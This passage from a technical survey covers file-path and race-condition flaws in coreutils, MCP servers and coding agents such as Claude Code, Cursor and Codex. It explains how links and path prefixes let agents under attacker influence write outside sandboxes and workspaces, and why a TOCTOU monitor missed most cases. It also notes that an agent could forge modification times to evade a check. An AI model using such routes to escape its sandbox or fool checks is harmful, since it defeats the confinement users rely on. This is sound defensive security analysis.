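| A safety check misses another path to the same directory | 3 | `chmod`, `rm` (2) |
| The program follows a link when it shouldn't | 3 | `ln`, `mv`, `tail` |
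| Everything else | 26 | Various |

Many of these repeat mistakes from earlier decades. `install`, which copies programs into place, deleted the old file and then created the new one without exclusive creation, so another user could insert a link in between. `chmod` blocked permission changes across the entire system only when the path was exactly `/`, so a link to the root directory got past the check. `rm` refused to delete the current directory when it was written as `.` but not as `./`. A user or a script could trigger the `chmod` and `rm` flaws by accident, even without an attacker.

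corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, an analysis by a Rust consultancy, notes that the audit found no buffer overflows or other memory errors, while GNU's tools have had several in recent years. So Rust appears to have helped with the flaws it was designed to prevent. It can't detect that a path leads somewhere else on the second call, because nothing in the program's memory has changed. corrode argues that such races may even be easier to avoid in C. Rust's most convenient file functions take a path and resolve it afresh each time, while C programmers commonly use the calls that work relative to a handle.

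uutils did have handle-based code for walking directory trees, but its developers had enabled it only on Linux. On macOS and FreeBSD, the same commands remained open to races, and this counted as one of the 44 CVEs.

Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` in version 26.04, released in April 2026, because of the races. Canonical wrote that the vast majority of the issues were fixed. Funk, who also works on GNU coreutils, tested a fully updated copy of 26.04 and found that `mkfifo`, which creates named pipes, still set permissions through a path after creating the pipe. GNU's version creates the pipe with the right permissions, then sets them again using `fchmodat2` with a flag that prevents it from following links. `tail`, which displays the end of a file as it grows, still followed a link that had replaced the file.

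In July, Ubuntu's developers had to go back to GNU's `cp` once more while they prepared a fix for the Rust version, according to an Ubuntu team report. In September, Holwerda (2026) relayed in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* that the uutils developers had fixed the races and that Ubuntu 26.10 would use the Rust versions of all three commands.

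## The reference filesystem server for AI agents: two flaws of 2025

Developers of file tools for AI agents have repeated some of the oldest mistakes in handling file paths. Two early cases involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Cursor and other agents use to connect models to outside software. Anthropic, which develops Claude, introduced MCP in late November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 programmers were downloading MCP software packages more than eight million times a week, and that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had adopted the protocol.

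An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. It gives each tool a name, a description and a list of accepted arguments. The harness shows these to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. A server on the user's own machine normally runs as a separate process with all the user's file permissions. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) points out that users see a call's arguments when they approve it, but that their approval doesn't limit which files the server can open. MCP lets a harness tell a server which directories to work in, but leaves enforcement to the server or the software around it.

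### The server and its allowed directories

Anthropic's filesystem server is one of several reference implementations, which show programmers how to build an MCP server. According to Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the project's documentation, the user names the allowed directories when starting the server, or the harness supplies them. The server should refuse any path outside them.

People also use the server directly. Anthropic (2026) offers a file connector for Claude that runs version 2026.7.4 of the server. Its 14 tools read, write, edit, move and search files, and create and list directories. None of them creates symbolic links, so a link in an allowed directory has to come from elsewhere, such as a downloaded project or another program.

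Other programmers have copied the design. pkg.go.dev's *mcp-filesystem* (2025) describes a Go version as fully compatible with the original. Its developer published this version on 29 June 2025, two days before Anthropic fixed the original. A faithful copy can reproduce the original's flaws, and its users don't automatically get the fixes.

### A sibling with a similar name

CVE-2025-53110 arose because the server tested whether the text of a requested path began with the text of an allowed directory. If Ana allowed only `/home/ana/project`, the server would also accept paths in `/home/ana/project-private`, a separate directory.

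| Requested path | Starts with the allowed text? | Inside the allowed directory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/home/ana/project/report.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `/home/ana/notes.txt` | No | No |
| `/home/ana/project-old/report.txt` | Yes | No |

Canonicalization doesn't help with the last path, which contains no links and no `..`. The mistake is in treating the path as a string of characters instead of a list of names. If the allowed directory has the components d₁ to dₘ and the requested path has the components p₁ to pₙ, the path is inside the directory exactly when

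n ≥ m and pᵢ = dᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

Here m is 3, and the third components, `project` and `project-old`, differ. The comparison of each pair still has to follow the filesystem's rules for which names are equivalent.

This flaw could also cause harm without an attacker. People often give an old copy of a project a name like `project-old`, and a model looking for an earlier version of a file could have read or changed that copy without the user's permission. In a test by the security company Cymulate, after the server had let Claude use a directory with a name similar to an allowed one, Claude listed the allowed directories again and commented that the discrepancy might be a security vulnerability.

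### A refusal that the server overrode

The other flaw, CVE-2025-53109, let links inside an allowed directory lead out of it. The server resolved links and checked whether their targets were in an allowed directory, but its error handling cancelled the refusal. The version of the code that Cymulate published shows how. Suppose `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` is a link to `/srv/shared/notes.txt`.

| Step | Result |
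| --- | --- |
| Compare the requested path | It starts with the allowed text, so the check continues |
| Resolve the links | `/srv/shared/notes.txt` |
| Compare the resolved path | It is outside, so the code raises an error |
| Handle the error | The code assumes the file doesn't exist yet and checks its parent directory instead |
| Resolve and compare the parent | `/home/ana/project`, which is allowed |
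| Return a path to open | The original path, which still leads through the link |

The programmers needed a special case for new files, because the server can't fully resolve the path to a file that doesn't exist yet. But they put this case in an error handler that also caught the server's own access-denied errors.

In this code, the mistake affected only links in the last component of a path. If `shared` were a link to `/srv/shared`, a request for `shared/report.txt` would also have reached the error handler. The server would then have resolved the parent directory to `/srv/shared` and refused the request, though with a misleading message that the parent didn't exist.

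In Cymulate's demonstration, an account with few rights created the link, and Claude followed it while running for a user with more rights. Setuid programs created the same difference in rights between the user who made a link and the program that followed it. Writing through a link could also let an attacker run code, because macOS starts programs named in certain files when the user logs in.

Elad Beber of Cymulate found both flaws and reported them to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and fixed both flaws in version 2025.7.1, released on 1 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) classifies the prefix flaw as path traversal, and NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025) classifies the other as link following. Both entries rate the severity 7.3 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) rates the link flaw 9.6, using an older version of the scoring system.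 The sources also disagree on whether 0.6.3 or 0.6.4 was the first safe release under the project's earlier numbering.

### What the repair closes

The repaired code in the project's public repository still resolves the requested path, but now compares the result with the allowed directories component by component. If the file doesn't exist, the server resolves and checks the parent directory. It creates new files in exclusive mode, which fails if the path already exists, and replaces an existing file by writing a temporary file and renaming it over the old one.

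| Step | What it prevents | Effect on a race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resolve the path | Following a link that already leads outside | Narrows it, because the path can change afterwards |
| Compare by component | Accepting a sibling with a similar name | None |
| Check a new file's parent | Creating a file in a directory outside | Narrows it, because the parent can change afterwards |
| Create exclusively | Writing through a link at the file's own name | Removes it for the last component only |
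| Replace by rename | The same, for an existing file | Removes it for the last component only |

Exclusive creation also covers a case that resolving links would miss. If a link points to a nonexistent file outside the allowed directories, resolving it produces the same error as a missing file, so the server checks only the link's parent directory. An ordinary write would then create the file outside the allowed directories. Exclusive creation fails instead, and the rename that follows replaces the link itself.

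Renaming also makes writes safer when a file has a second hard link outside the allowed directory, because the file outside keeps its old contents. It doesn't protect reads.

The race remains for reads because the validation returns a path, not a file handle. Using the resolved path narrows the race, since later changes to the original link no longer matter, but another process, such as a build script, could still replace a directory in that path before the server opens the file. The same swap could redirect a write. On Linux, opening files through `openat2` with the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag would prevent this, but the server also runs on macOS, where Cymulate tested it, and macOS doesn't have that call.

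### The same mistakes in Claude Code and a Git server

Beber also found the prefix comparison in Anthropic's Claude Code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) states that versions before 0.2.111 compared prefixes instead of canonical paths, so Claude Code could access files outside its working directory. To exploit this, an attacker had to find or create a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, and get untrusted content into the model's context. The entry gives severity scores of 7.7 and 9.1 under different versions of the scoring system.

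GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) reports that by the time the flaw became public in August 2025, Anthropic had forced users of all versions before 1.0.24 to update. A vendor can force updates to a product that updates itself, but not to every copy of a reference server that other people have adapted.

Anthropic's reference server for Git had several path flaws too. Users could restrict it to one repository, but before version 2025.12.17 it didn't properly check that later requests stayed within that repository (CVE-2025-68145). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) concludes from this flaw that a check must use the same normalized path as the operation that follows. Python's tarfile filters failed for the same reason when the extraction code resolved paths differently from the filters.

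In two other cases, the Git server had no check at all. Huang and colleagues explain that its `git_init` tool could turn any writable directory into a repository (CVE-2025-68143). Checking that later requests stayed inside the repository wouldn't have helped, because the repository itself was in the wrong place. Anthropic removed the tool. The `git_add` tool accepted files from outside the repository, and a later request to show the pending changes returned their contents (CVE-2026-27735). The server had called a Python library that didn't enforce the boundary. The fix passes the request to Git's own command-line program, which rejects such files.

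### How common path flaws are in MCP servers

Researchers have scanned the code of many MCP servers, but their results depend heavily on what they looked for. Hasan and colleagues used SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) combined several analysis tools with a language model check and matched the results to MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses. Huang and colleagues used a language model to look specifically for unsafe handling of paths and links.

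| Study | Servers analysed | What it looked for | Servers with findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | General security flaws | 42 (7.2%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222, all in Python | Weaknesses of many kinds | 191 (86.0%) |
| Huang and colleagues | 4,292 | Path and link flaws | 2,818 (65.7%) |

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 open-source servers but scanned only those with at least ten stars on GitHub, so the 7.2% is a share of 583 servers. Half of the affected servers exposed credentials such as passwords or access keys. Path traversal was not among the eight types of flaw in the results. The closest type, insecure creation of temporary files, affected only 0.2% of servers. Earlier studies had found path traversal to be among the most common flaws in Python and JavaScript packages, and most MCP servers are written in those languages, so the scanner probably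 missed it here.

The 65.7% from Huang and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it counts suspected flaws. Of their scan's 10,304 findings, 36.4% were missing path checks, and 61.6% came from the four other main rules combined, which covered prefix comparison, link races, blocklists and unsafe handling of web addresses. Some of the web address findings concern flaws that wouldn't expose local files.

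The link-race rule connects TOCTTOU races in agents with MCP threats, which researchers usually study separately. Rashidi found that papers on the two subjects rarely cite each other, although both deal with checks whose results may no longer hold.

To confirm some of their findings, Huang and colleagues planted a file with fake credentials outside the directories a tool should need. They then ran three tests:

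- Without a sandbox, a malicious request had to return the planted credentials.
- In a sandbox limited to the directories the tool needed, a normal request had to succeed.
- In the same sandbox, the malicious request had to fail to return the credentials.

The researchers confirmed 150 cases, each a combination of a tool and a sandbox policy. For 14 of these, they relied on other evidence, such as changes to files, instead of the planted text. The sandbox stopped all 150 by definition, since a case counted only if it passed the third test. The 150 cases also don't give a rate for MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose which candidates to test.

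Faulty checks made up most of the scan's findings, but only 38 of the confirmed cases involved getting past a check, and most of the others had none. Fixing prefix comparisons would therefore leave many servers exposed. The tests concentrated on reading files, so they don't show how often a tool could overwrite or delete a file outside its directory. The researchers also had to infer which directories each tool needed, and they didn't measure how accurate those inferences were.

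He and colleagues searched the CVE database for MCP flaws disclosed from January 2025 to February 2026 and found 119 records, many of them about unrelated technologies with the same abbreviation. After removing these, duplicates and incomplete entries, they had 24 flaws. Five were path traversal and seven were command injection, in which a server runs commands hidden in its input. The researchers rated 21 of the 24 as high or critical. With a similar search, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started from 116 CVE records and kept 35, so the number of known flaws depends on how researchers select them. The records also reflect which servers people examine, since three of the 24 flaws were in Anthropic's Git server.

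Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the packages programmers use to build servers. Python servers accounted for just over half of the missing checks. Servers written for Node, the JavaScript system that the filesystem server uses, accounted for 57% to 63% of the findings under each faulty-check rule. MCP's official TypeScript package, which many Node programmers use, has no function for keeping a path inside a directory, so they write their own. Huang and colleagues recommend adding one to the package. They also propose that each tool declare which files it needs, so that the harness can show the declaration to the user and restrict the server process to those files.

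## Coding agents with a sandboxed shell and unsandboxed file tools

Claude Code, Cursor and the code editor Zed can run the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, but their file tools work outside it with all the user's permissions. Both kinds of tool use the same workspace, so a shell command can change where a path leads before a file tool opens it. Security advisories from 2026 describe two flaws in how Claude Code checked its file tools' paths and one such flaw in Cursor.

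### Two routes to the same files

The harness checks a file tool's path before the call, while the operating system limits a sandboxed shell command as it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can therefore run sandboxed commands without asking the user about each one. By default, these commands can write to the working directory and a temporary directory, and can read most of the computer's file system.

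Suppose Ana wants to stop Claude Code from reading `/srv/shared/salaries.txt`. She can add a deny rule for the Read tool or add a `denyRead` entry to the sandbox settings.

| Setting | Read tool | Sandboxed shell commands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deny rule | Blocked | Blocked, because Claude Code adds the rule to the sandbox |
| `denyRead` entry | Unaffected | Blocked |

According to the University of Vermont's guide to these settings, the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. If the sandbox is off, the deny rule still covers commands that Claude Code recognises, such as `cat`, but not a script that opens the file directly.

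Cursor also sandboxes shell commands. According to Cursor's *Terminal*, a separate setting called External-File Protection stops the agent from automatically changing files outside the workspace. Inside the workspace, the agent can edit most files without approval, and the changes go straight to disk, according to a June copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes (2026). Zed's sandbox covers the terminal and a tool that fetches web pages, but Zed warns that the sandbox "does nothing" to protect users from the agent's edit tool.

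With two routes, developers also have to keep two sets of checks consistent. In OpenAI's Codex, the check on the file-editing tool used an older form of the sandbox policy, which could leave out folders the user had blocked. The harness could then automatically approve edits in those folders, as the Codex contributor bolinfest (2026) explains in *safety*. The developers fixed this in March 2026.

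### Deny rules that checked only the link's name

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), the first of the three flaws was that Claude Code before version 2.1.7 didn't strictly enforce deny rules when it reached a file through a symbolic link. If Ana's project contained `latest.txt`, a link to the salaries file, Claude Code could read the file through the link despite her rule.

This could happen without an attacker. People create such links to reach shared files from inside a project, and a model looking through the project may well open one. GitHub rated the flaw only 2.3 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), published four months earlier, reports that Anthropic had fixed almost the same flaw in version 1.0.120. Neither entry explains why it needed a second fix.

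The flaw violated the old principle that a program should base its access decision on the file it will open, whatever name the request uses. MITRE's advice to canonicalize a path before comparing it follows from this principle. A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions teaches the same rule: "Resolve the object before checking the boundary".

Claude Code now checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. Let r(p) be the location that path p leads to. Let D(p) be true if a deny rule covers p, and A(p) if an allow rule does. As Anthropic describes the current rules, Claude Code blocks a request if

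D(p) ∨ D(r(p)),

and an allow rule can approve it only if

A(p) ∧ A(r(p)).

A link therefore can't help a request avoid a deny rule or qualify for an allow rule. Checking only r(p) would miss a deny rule that covers the link's own name.

The path in the rule may also contain a link. On macOS, `/etc` is a link to `/private/etc`. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a deny rule for files in `/etc` didn't apply to requests that used `/private/etc`. The rule now applies to both paths.

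### Two confined tools and a write outside the workspace

CVE-2026-39861 arose from the combination of a sandboxed shell and unsandboxed file tools. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) explains that before Claude Code version 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a link in the workspace that pointed outside it. The link was only a new entry in a directory the command could already change, and the sandbox still prevented the command from writing to the link's target. But if Claude Code itself later wrote to a path through the link, it followed the link and changed a file outside the workspace without asking the user.

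Neither component could write outside the workspace alone. Let W be the workspace. The harness treated a path in W as safe, which is correct only if

p ∈ W implies r(p) ∈ W.

A sandboxed command could add one link that made a path inside the workspace lead to a file outside it. Testing the shell and the file tools separately could easily have missed this, because each stayed within its limits until the other changed the workspace.

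A program shouldn't rely on names that a less privileged program can change. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on another's behalf. xterm was one when it wrote a user's log as root, and so was `docker cp` when it followed a container's links on the host. But in Claude Code, the sandboxed shell and the unsandboxed file tools run under the same user's account, so defences that distinguish between accounts, such as `safe-open`, wouldn't have helped.

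GitHub rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10, while NVD rated it 10.0 under an older version of the scoring system. NVD assumed that an attack needs no action from the user, but GitHub assumed some user involvement and other preconditions. GitHub's assumptions fit the description better, because an attacker could exploit the flaw reliably only by getting untrusted content into the model's context. When the entry appeared in April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency recorded no exploitation.

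The same combination could also cause an accident. A build tool might link a workspace folder to a cache shared by several projects. If the agent later edited a file in that folder, it would change the cache for all of them.

A sandboxed command can also influence programs outside the sandbox without creating a link. Claude Code loads settings and starts helper programs from files in the workspace, so its sandbox blocks writes to those files even though the rest of the workspace is writable. Codex keeps a project's `.git` directory read-only. When `.git` is a file that points to the real Git directory, Codex protects that directory too, according to OpenAI's documentation. These protections can't cover every file that matters. Zed's *Sandboxing* points out that an agent can edit a build file that the user later runs outside the sandbox.

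### A path that Cursor could not resolve

Cursor resolved links before its agent wrote a file, to confirm that the file was in the workspace. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026) explains that before version 3.0, if Cursor couldn't resolve the links, it fell back to the original path and wrote to it without approval. If that path was a link leading outside the workspace, the write went through the link. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) classifies the flaw as link following.

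The check failed open, as Python's tarfile filters had. Under the older principle, a program should refuse access unless it has established that access is safe, so it should also refuse when the check ends in an error.

Programmers can't refuse every path that fails to resolve, because a new file's path doesn't resolve until the file exists. Anthropic's reference filesystem server, for example, needed an exception for new files. A safe check therefore has to distinguish a new name from a symbolic link whose target is missing.

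| Requested path | Result of resolving it | Cursor before 3.0 | A check that fails closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An existing file in the workspace | Inside | Writes | Writes |
| A link to an existing file outside | Outside | Asks first | Asks first |
| A new file in the workspace | Error | Writes | Checks the parent directory, then uses exclusive creation |
| A link that it can't resolve | Error | Writes through the link | Refuses |

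A program can separate the last two cases by examining the final name without following it.

The Cursor flaw scores 9.3 or 9.8 out of 10 in INCIBE's entry, depending on the version of the scoring system. The flaw let an agent under an attacker's influence change any file the user could, including files that would let later commands run outside the sandbox. Cursor's developers had already fixed another file name check that had missed protected names written with different capitalization.

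### Whether trusting a folder means accepting its links

*GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that the security company Wiz had found assistants whose approval prompts showed a link's name but not its destination. The vendors disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability.

| Vendor | View of the report | Response by July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
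| Amazon | A vulnerability | Fixed, as CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | A vulnerability | Fixed in version 3.0, as CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google | A vulnerability | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Outside its threat model | Added a warning and began resolving links |
| Augment and Windsurf | Acknowledged the report | No fix |

Anthropic's first reason was that users must confirm that they trust a directory before Claude Code starts work there. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic also argued that the user had explicitly approved the edit. On this view, users are responsible for which directories they trust and which edits they accept.

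Trusting a project already carries considerable risk. If the user builds it, its build scripts can run code with the user's permissions, so a malicious author may not need a link. The user may also have created the link on purpose, and a harness can't tell that from the link alone. Anthropic's position is consistent with its treatment of CVE-2026-39861 as a vulnerability, because there Claude Code wrote outside the workspace without asking for the user's approval.

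Amazon applies a different standard for what counts as a vulnerability. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes two flaws in the software behind its coding assistant. The first could allow commands from a project's configuration files to run, but only after the user had agreed to trust the workspace. Amazon still treated it as a vulnerability. Cursor could hardly have relied on such an agreement, because its June documentation lists workspace trust as off by default.

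According to Zed's documentation, a filesystem sandbox is secure only if the path the user saw when approving access matches the file or directory the agent can then reach. This is a reason to show the user the destination when asking for approval.

This is the stronger argument for links that lead outside the workspace. A user who trusts a folder hasn't necessarily agreed to changes elsewhere, and a link can appear later, for instance through a project update or a sandboxed command. The comparison with build scripts is also weaker when the shell sandbox is on, because the sandbox limits what a malicious build script can write but not what a file tool can write by following a malicious link.

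In practice, Anthropic has moved towards the other vendors. Forkast reports that Claude Code gained a link warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026, and ITPro reports that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links. The vendors still disagree, mostly about how to classify the flaw, and the classification affects users. In its bulletin, Amazon lists the affected versions and tells anyone who maintains a modified copy to apply the fix. Companies that track CVE numbers may miss a change that a vendor ships as an ordinary improvement. ITPro found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

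### What the repairs cost people who use links

Developers use links to share data between projects, keep large folders on another disk, or store settings in a version-controlled folder. Each fix makes some of these uses more difficult.

| Repair | Where vendors use it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check both the requested path and its target | Claude Code | A linked folder outside the project needs its own allow rule |
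| Show the target in the approval prompt | Claude Code, for some writes that lead outside | More interruptions, and the user has to judge an unfamiliar path |
| Refuse to write to a link | Claude Code's Edit and Write tools | The model has to repeat the request with the target's path |
| Refuse a path that can't be resolved | Claude Code's file tools | The user has to repair the link first |
| Put the file tools in the sandbox too | Containers and virtual machines | The agent loses access to files and settings outside |

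Claude Code refuses to write if the last component of the path is a link, but a link earlier in the path may be legitimate. If such a link leads outside the working directories, the mode that normally accepts edits automatically does not accept the write. In auto mode, where a separate model usually decides, Claude Code asks the user instead, unless an allow rule covers the write. The prompt shows the real destination. When a tool opens the approved file, it checks that the path still leads to the approved location.

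When a user lets Zed's sandboxed commands write to a directory, Zed opens the directory and keeps the handle. Replacing the directory with a link then doesn't change where the commands may write. This protection isn't guaranteed for files on a Windows drive that Zed reaches through Windows Subsystem for Linux. Zed's developers couldn't exploit the weakness in tests, but they found no documentation that ruled out an exploit.

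Resolving links at the wrong stage can also break legitimate work. Codex used to convert a linked workspace's path to its real location too early, while the sandboxed process still used the path through the link, so shell commands and file edits failed in such workspaces, according to OpenAI's notes on the fix. Codex now checks policy against the path the process uses, and sets up the sandbox with the real location.

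Claude Code's sandbox can block more writes than the user expects. On macOS, if `~/.claude` is a link into a folder of version-controlled settings, the sandbox also blocks writes to the real location. Sandboxed commands then can't update those settings, even when the user is working in that folder. Allowing these writes would let a command change the rules that Claude Code applies to it.

Putting the file tools inside the same boundary as the shell removes the mismatch between the two routes. Anthropic's documentation describes how to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, which also confines its MCP servers and the scripts it starts automatically. OpenAI has begun to route Codex's file-editing tool through the filesystem layer of the agent's environment, and its notes on that change mention new sandbox tests for the tool.

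This stronger confinement affects ordinary work the most. A link to a folder outside the container won't work unless the user also shares that folder, and an absolute link may lead to a different file inside the container. According to Docker's documentation, its sandboxes load settings from the project but not personal settings from folders such as `~/.cursor`. Programs that copy files between the sandbox and the host also need protection against links, as `sbx cp` did.

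## Files that change between an agent's tool calls

The flaws in coding agents described so far arose when a harness checked or opened a path. Errors can also occur when a file changes between tool calls. An agent reads the file in one call, the model reasons about the contents, and a later call acts on that reasoning even though the contents may have changed. Neither safe path handling nor an open handle prevents this, because they can ensure that a program uses the right file but not that its contents stay the same.

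The gap between an agent's tool calls is long by the standards of older software. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a tool call takes milliseconds, while the model may reason for seconds or minutes before the next one. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that whatever a tool returns stays in the agent's context, the running record from which the model works. If a file changes in the meantime, the model keeps relying on the old contents unless the agent reads the file again or the harness reports the change.

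A file may change between an agent's tool calls by accident, as when a build process rewrites it. An attacker with write access can also change it deliberately, for example by replacing a configuration file after the agent has inspected it.

### The TOCTOU-Bench study

In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Lilienthal and Hong published the first study of this race in AI agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a framework for testing agents against prompt injection, and removed the injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls. They named the remaining 66 tasks TOCTOU-Bench. They then checked each task's reference sequence of tool calls by hand, and labelled the task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. Of the 66 tasks, 56 met this criterion.

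The tasks involve bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings, mail, calendars and cloud drives, not files on the user's machine. In one, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The labels mark opportunities for a race, so the study doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

Using GPT-4o as the model, Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences:

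- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request before the agent plans its work. For example, a request to check that a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open it only if it exists at that moment.
- Monitoring looks for risky pairs of calls. GPT-4o labels the pairs in advance from the tools' descriptions, and the monitor stops the agent when its calls match one.
- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model doesn't reason between the two operations.

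| Defence | What they measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt rewriting | Vulnerable plans among the 66 tasks | Fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Share of vulnerable sequences detected | 25% for the reference sequences, 14% for the agent's own |
| Fused tools | Average gap between the two calls, in the Slack tasks | Fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three | Executed runs that contained a vulnerability | Fell from 12% to 8% |

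Rewriting had little effect, probably because the requests were so explicit that the agent had few other ways to carry them out. The monitor missed most cases because it used only the tools' descriptions, not the request or the plan.

The combined result is hard to interpret. Lilienthal and Hong manually judged 55 of 66 plans (83%) to be vulnerable, so the 12% must be a narrower count. It may include only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about 8, which is 12% of 66. If so, the fall to 8% shows that the monitor flagged fewer runs, and the count left out most of the vulnerable ones.

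Later work has used other tasks, so it does not show whether a newer model would do better than GPT-4o on TOCTOU-Bench. Rashidi found only one follow-up study, which showed that the race was common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests agents in simulated environments that can change abruptly at any step. According to *EnvOS* (2026), it found that acting on outdated information was a dominant cause of failure. *EnvOS* itself makes a harmless change between an agent's check and its action. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) is closer to coding agents because its 40 tasks use files. It puts a false fact in a file, lets the agent read it, and immediately restores the correct text. The agent can still get the answer wrong because the false fact remains in its context.

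### What a shorter gap is worth

Shortening the gap does help against accidents. Suppose other programs change a file at random moments, on average λ times per second. The chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is

1 − e^(−λt).

For a file that changes once a minute on average, the formula gives a 2.8% chance of a change during a 1.70-second gap and a 0.12% chance during a 0.07-second gap. It doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose when to make the change. Attackers found ways to slow Unix programs down and win races that repeated permission checks had seemed to make nearly impossible to win.

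The log of the coffee-mug task shows another weakness of the fused tools. By the time the monitor intervened, the model had read the channels and written its reply. The fused tool fetched the list of channels again, then sent that reply with its text and destination still based on the earlier reads, which were about one to two seconds old. A fresh read protects the user only if the tool compares the result with what the model relied on and cancels the action when they differ. Lilienthal and Hong don't describe such a comparison.

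### A lost update between two agents

In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents work on a shared file, `utils.py`. Agent A makes one function faster, while agent B fixes a bug in another function. Their work could proceed as follows, with illustrative times.

| Time | Action | Contents of `utils.py` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | A reads the file | Version 1, with neither change |
| 5 s | B reads the file | Version 1, with neither change |
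| 40 s | B writes the whole file back | Version 2, with the bug fix |
| 60 s | A writes the whole file back | Version 3, with the faster function but without the bug fix |

A's copy came from version 1, so writing it back removes B's fix. Database researchers call this a lost update. Neither agent gets an error, and both report success.

Atomic replacement, in which a program writes a new file and renames it over the old one, ensures that anyone who opens `utils.py` gets a complete old version or a complete new one. But the rename succeeds whatever the old file contains, so A's version still replaces B's.

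A version-checked edit does prevent it. When an agent reads a file, the tool also returns a version number or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents). The agent sends this value back with its write, and the tool rejects the write if the file's current value is different. At 60 seconds, A would send version 1, but the file would be at version 2. A would get an error, reread the file and add its change to B's.

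Checking only the file that an agent is about to write isn't always enough. In another example from Yang and colleagues, A reads `utils.py` and then writes `main.py`, which calls a function from `utils.py`. Meanwhile, B renames that function. Nobody else has touched `main.py`, so A's write would pass the check, but the program would break.

STORM, a system that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, developed for several agents in one workspace, therefore checks everything an agent has read. Let S be the set of files the agent has read, seen(g) the version of file g that it saw, and now(g) the current version. STORM accepts a write only if

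seen(g) = now(g) for every file g in S.

If it refuses, it returns the target's current contents and a list of the other files that have changed. It also briefly reserves the target for the refused agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

If someone changes a file at any point between the agent's read and its write, STORM refuses the write, however long or short that gap is. This requires comparing the contents and writing the file in one indivisible step. Standard Unix file calls have no way to replace a file only if its contents are unchanged, so STORM has to handle every write itself. It can't do this for shell commands, which change files directly, so it can only detect those changes afterwards.

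A version check can also block harmless work. STORM tracks whole files, so it rejects an edit to one function if another agent has changed a different function in the same file. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to promote a data snapshot that was marked as validated when the agent read it. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes the promotion unsafe. Checking that the snapshot is still valid at the moment of promotion would allow the promotion after an audit note and block it after a failed validation. This works only if the programmer knows which condition to check, which is difficult to work out for source code that a model has read and interpreted.

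### Checks in current editing tools

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Edit tool takes the old text and its replacement from the model, and makes the change only if the old text appears in the file exactly as written and only once. If the file has changed since Claude last read it, the edit can still go ahead when the old text matches. The result then includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that Claude reads it again before making edits that depend on them.

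In the `utils.py` example, this would preserve both agents' work, because A would replace only the text of its own function. It wouldn't stop A from writing a call to a function that B had renamed in another file.

An earlier version apparently had a stricter rule. The blogger finisky, in *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, describes a check that compared the file's modification time with the time of Claude's last read. Modification times are weaker evidence than a hash, because a program can reset them. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes a system that gives each agent its own copy of a project, acknowledges that the system's comparison misses an edit if an agent keeps the file the same size and restores the old modification time. An agent could easily do this deliberately, though it is unlikely to happen by accident.

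Claude Code's Write tool, which replaces a whole file, has a looser requirement. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read an existing file before overwriting it. Newer models can overwrite a file they haven't read in the session if the Read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't need the user's permission. Anthropic makes exceptions for notebooks and for files that Claude has read only in part. The rule doesn't cover whether the file has changed since Claude read it, so a lost update is still possible.

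When a harness keeps converted copies of documents, a search may return text from an old version. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace that compares hashes, marks the affected copies as out of date and queues them for conversion again.

### Locks, notices and separate copies

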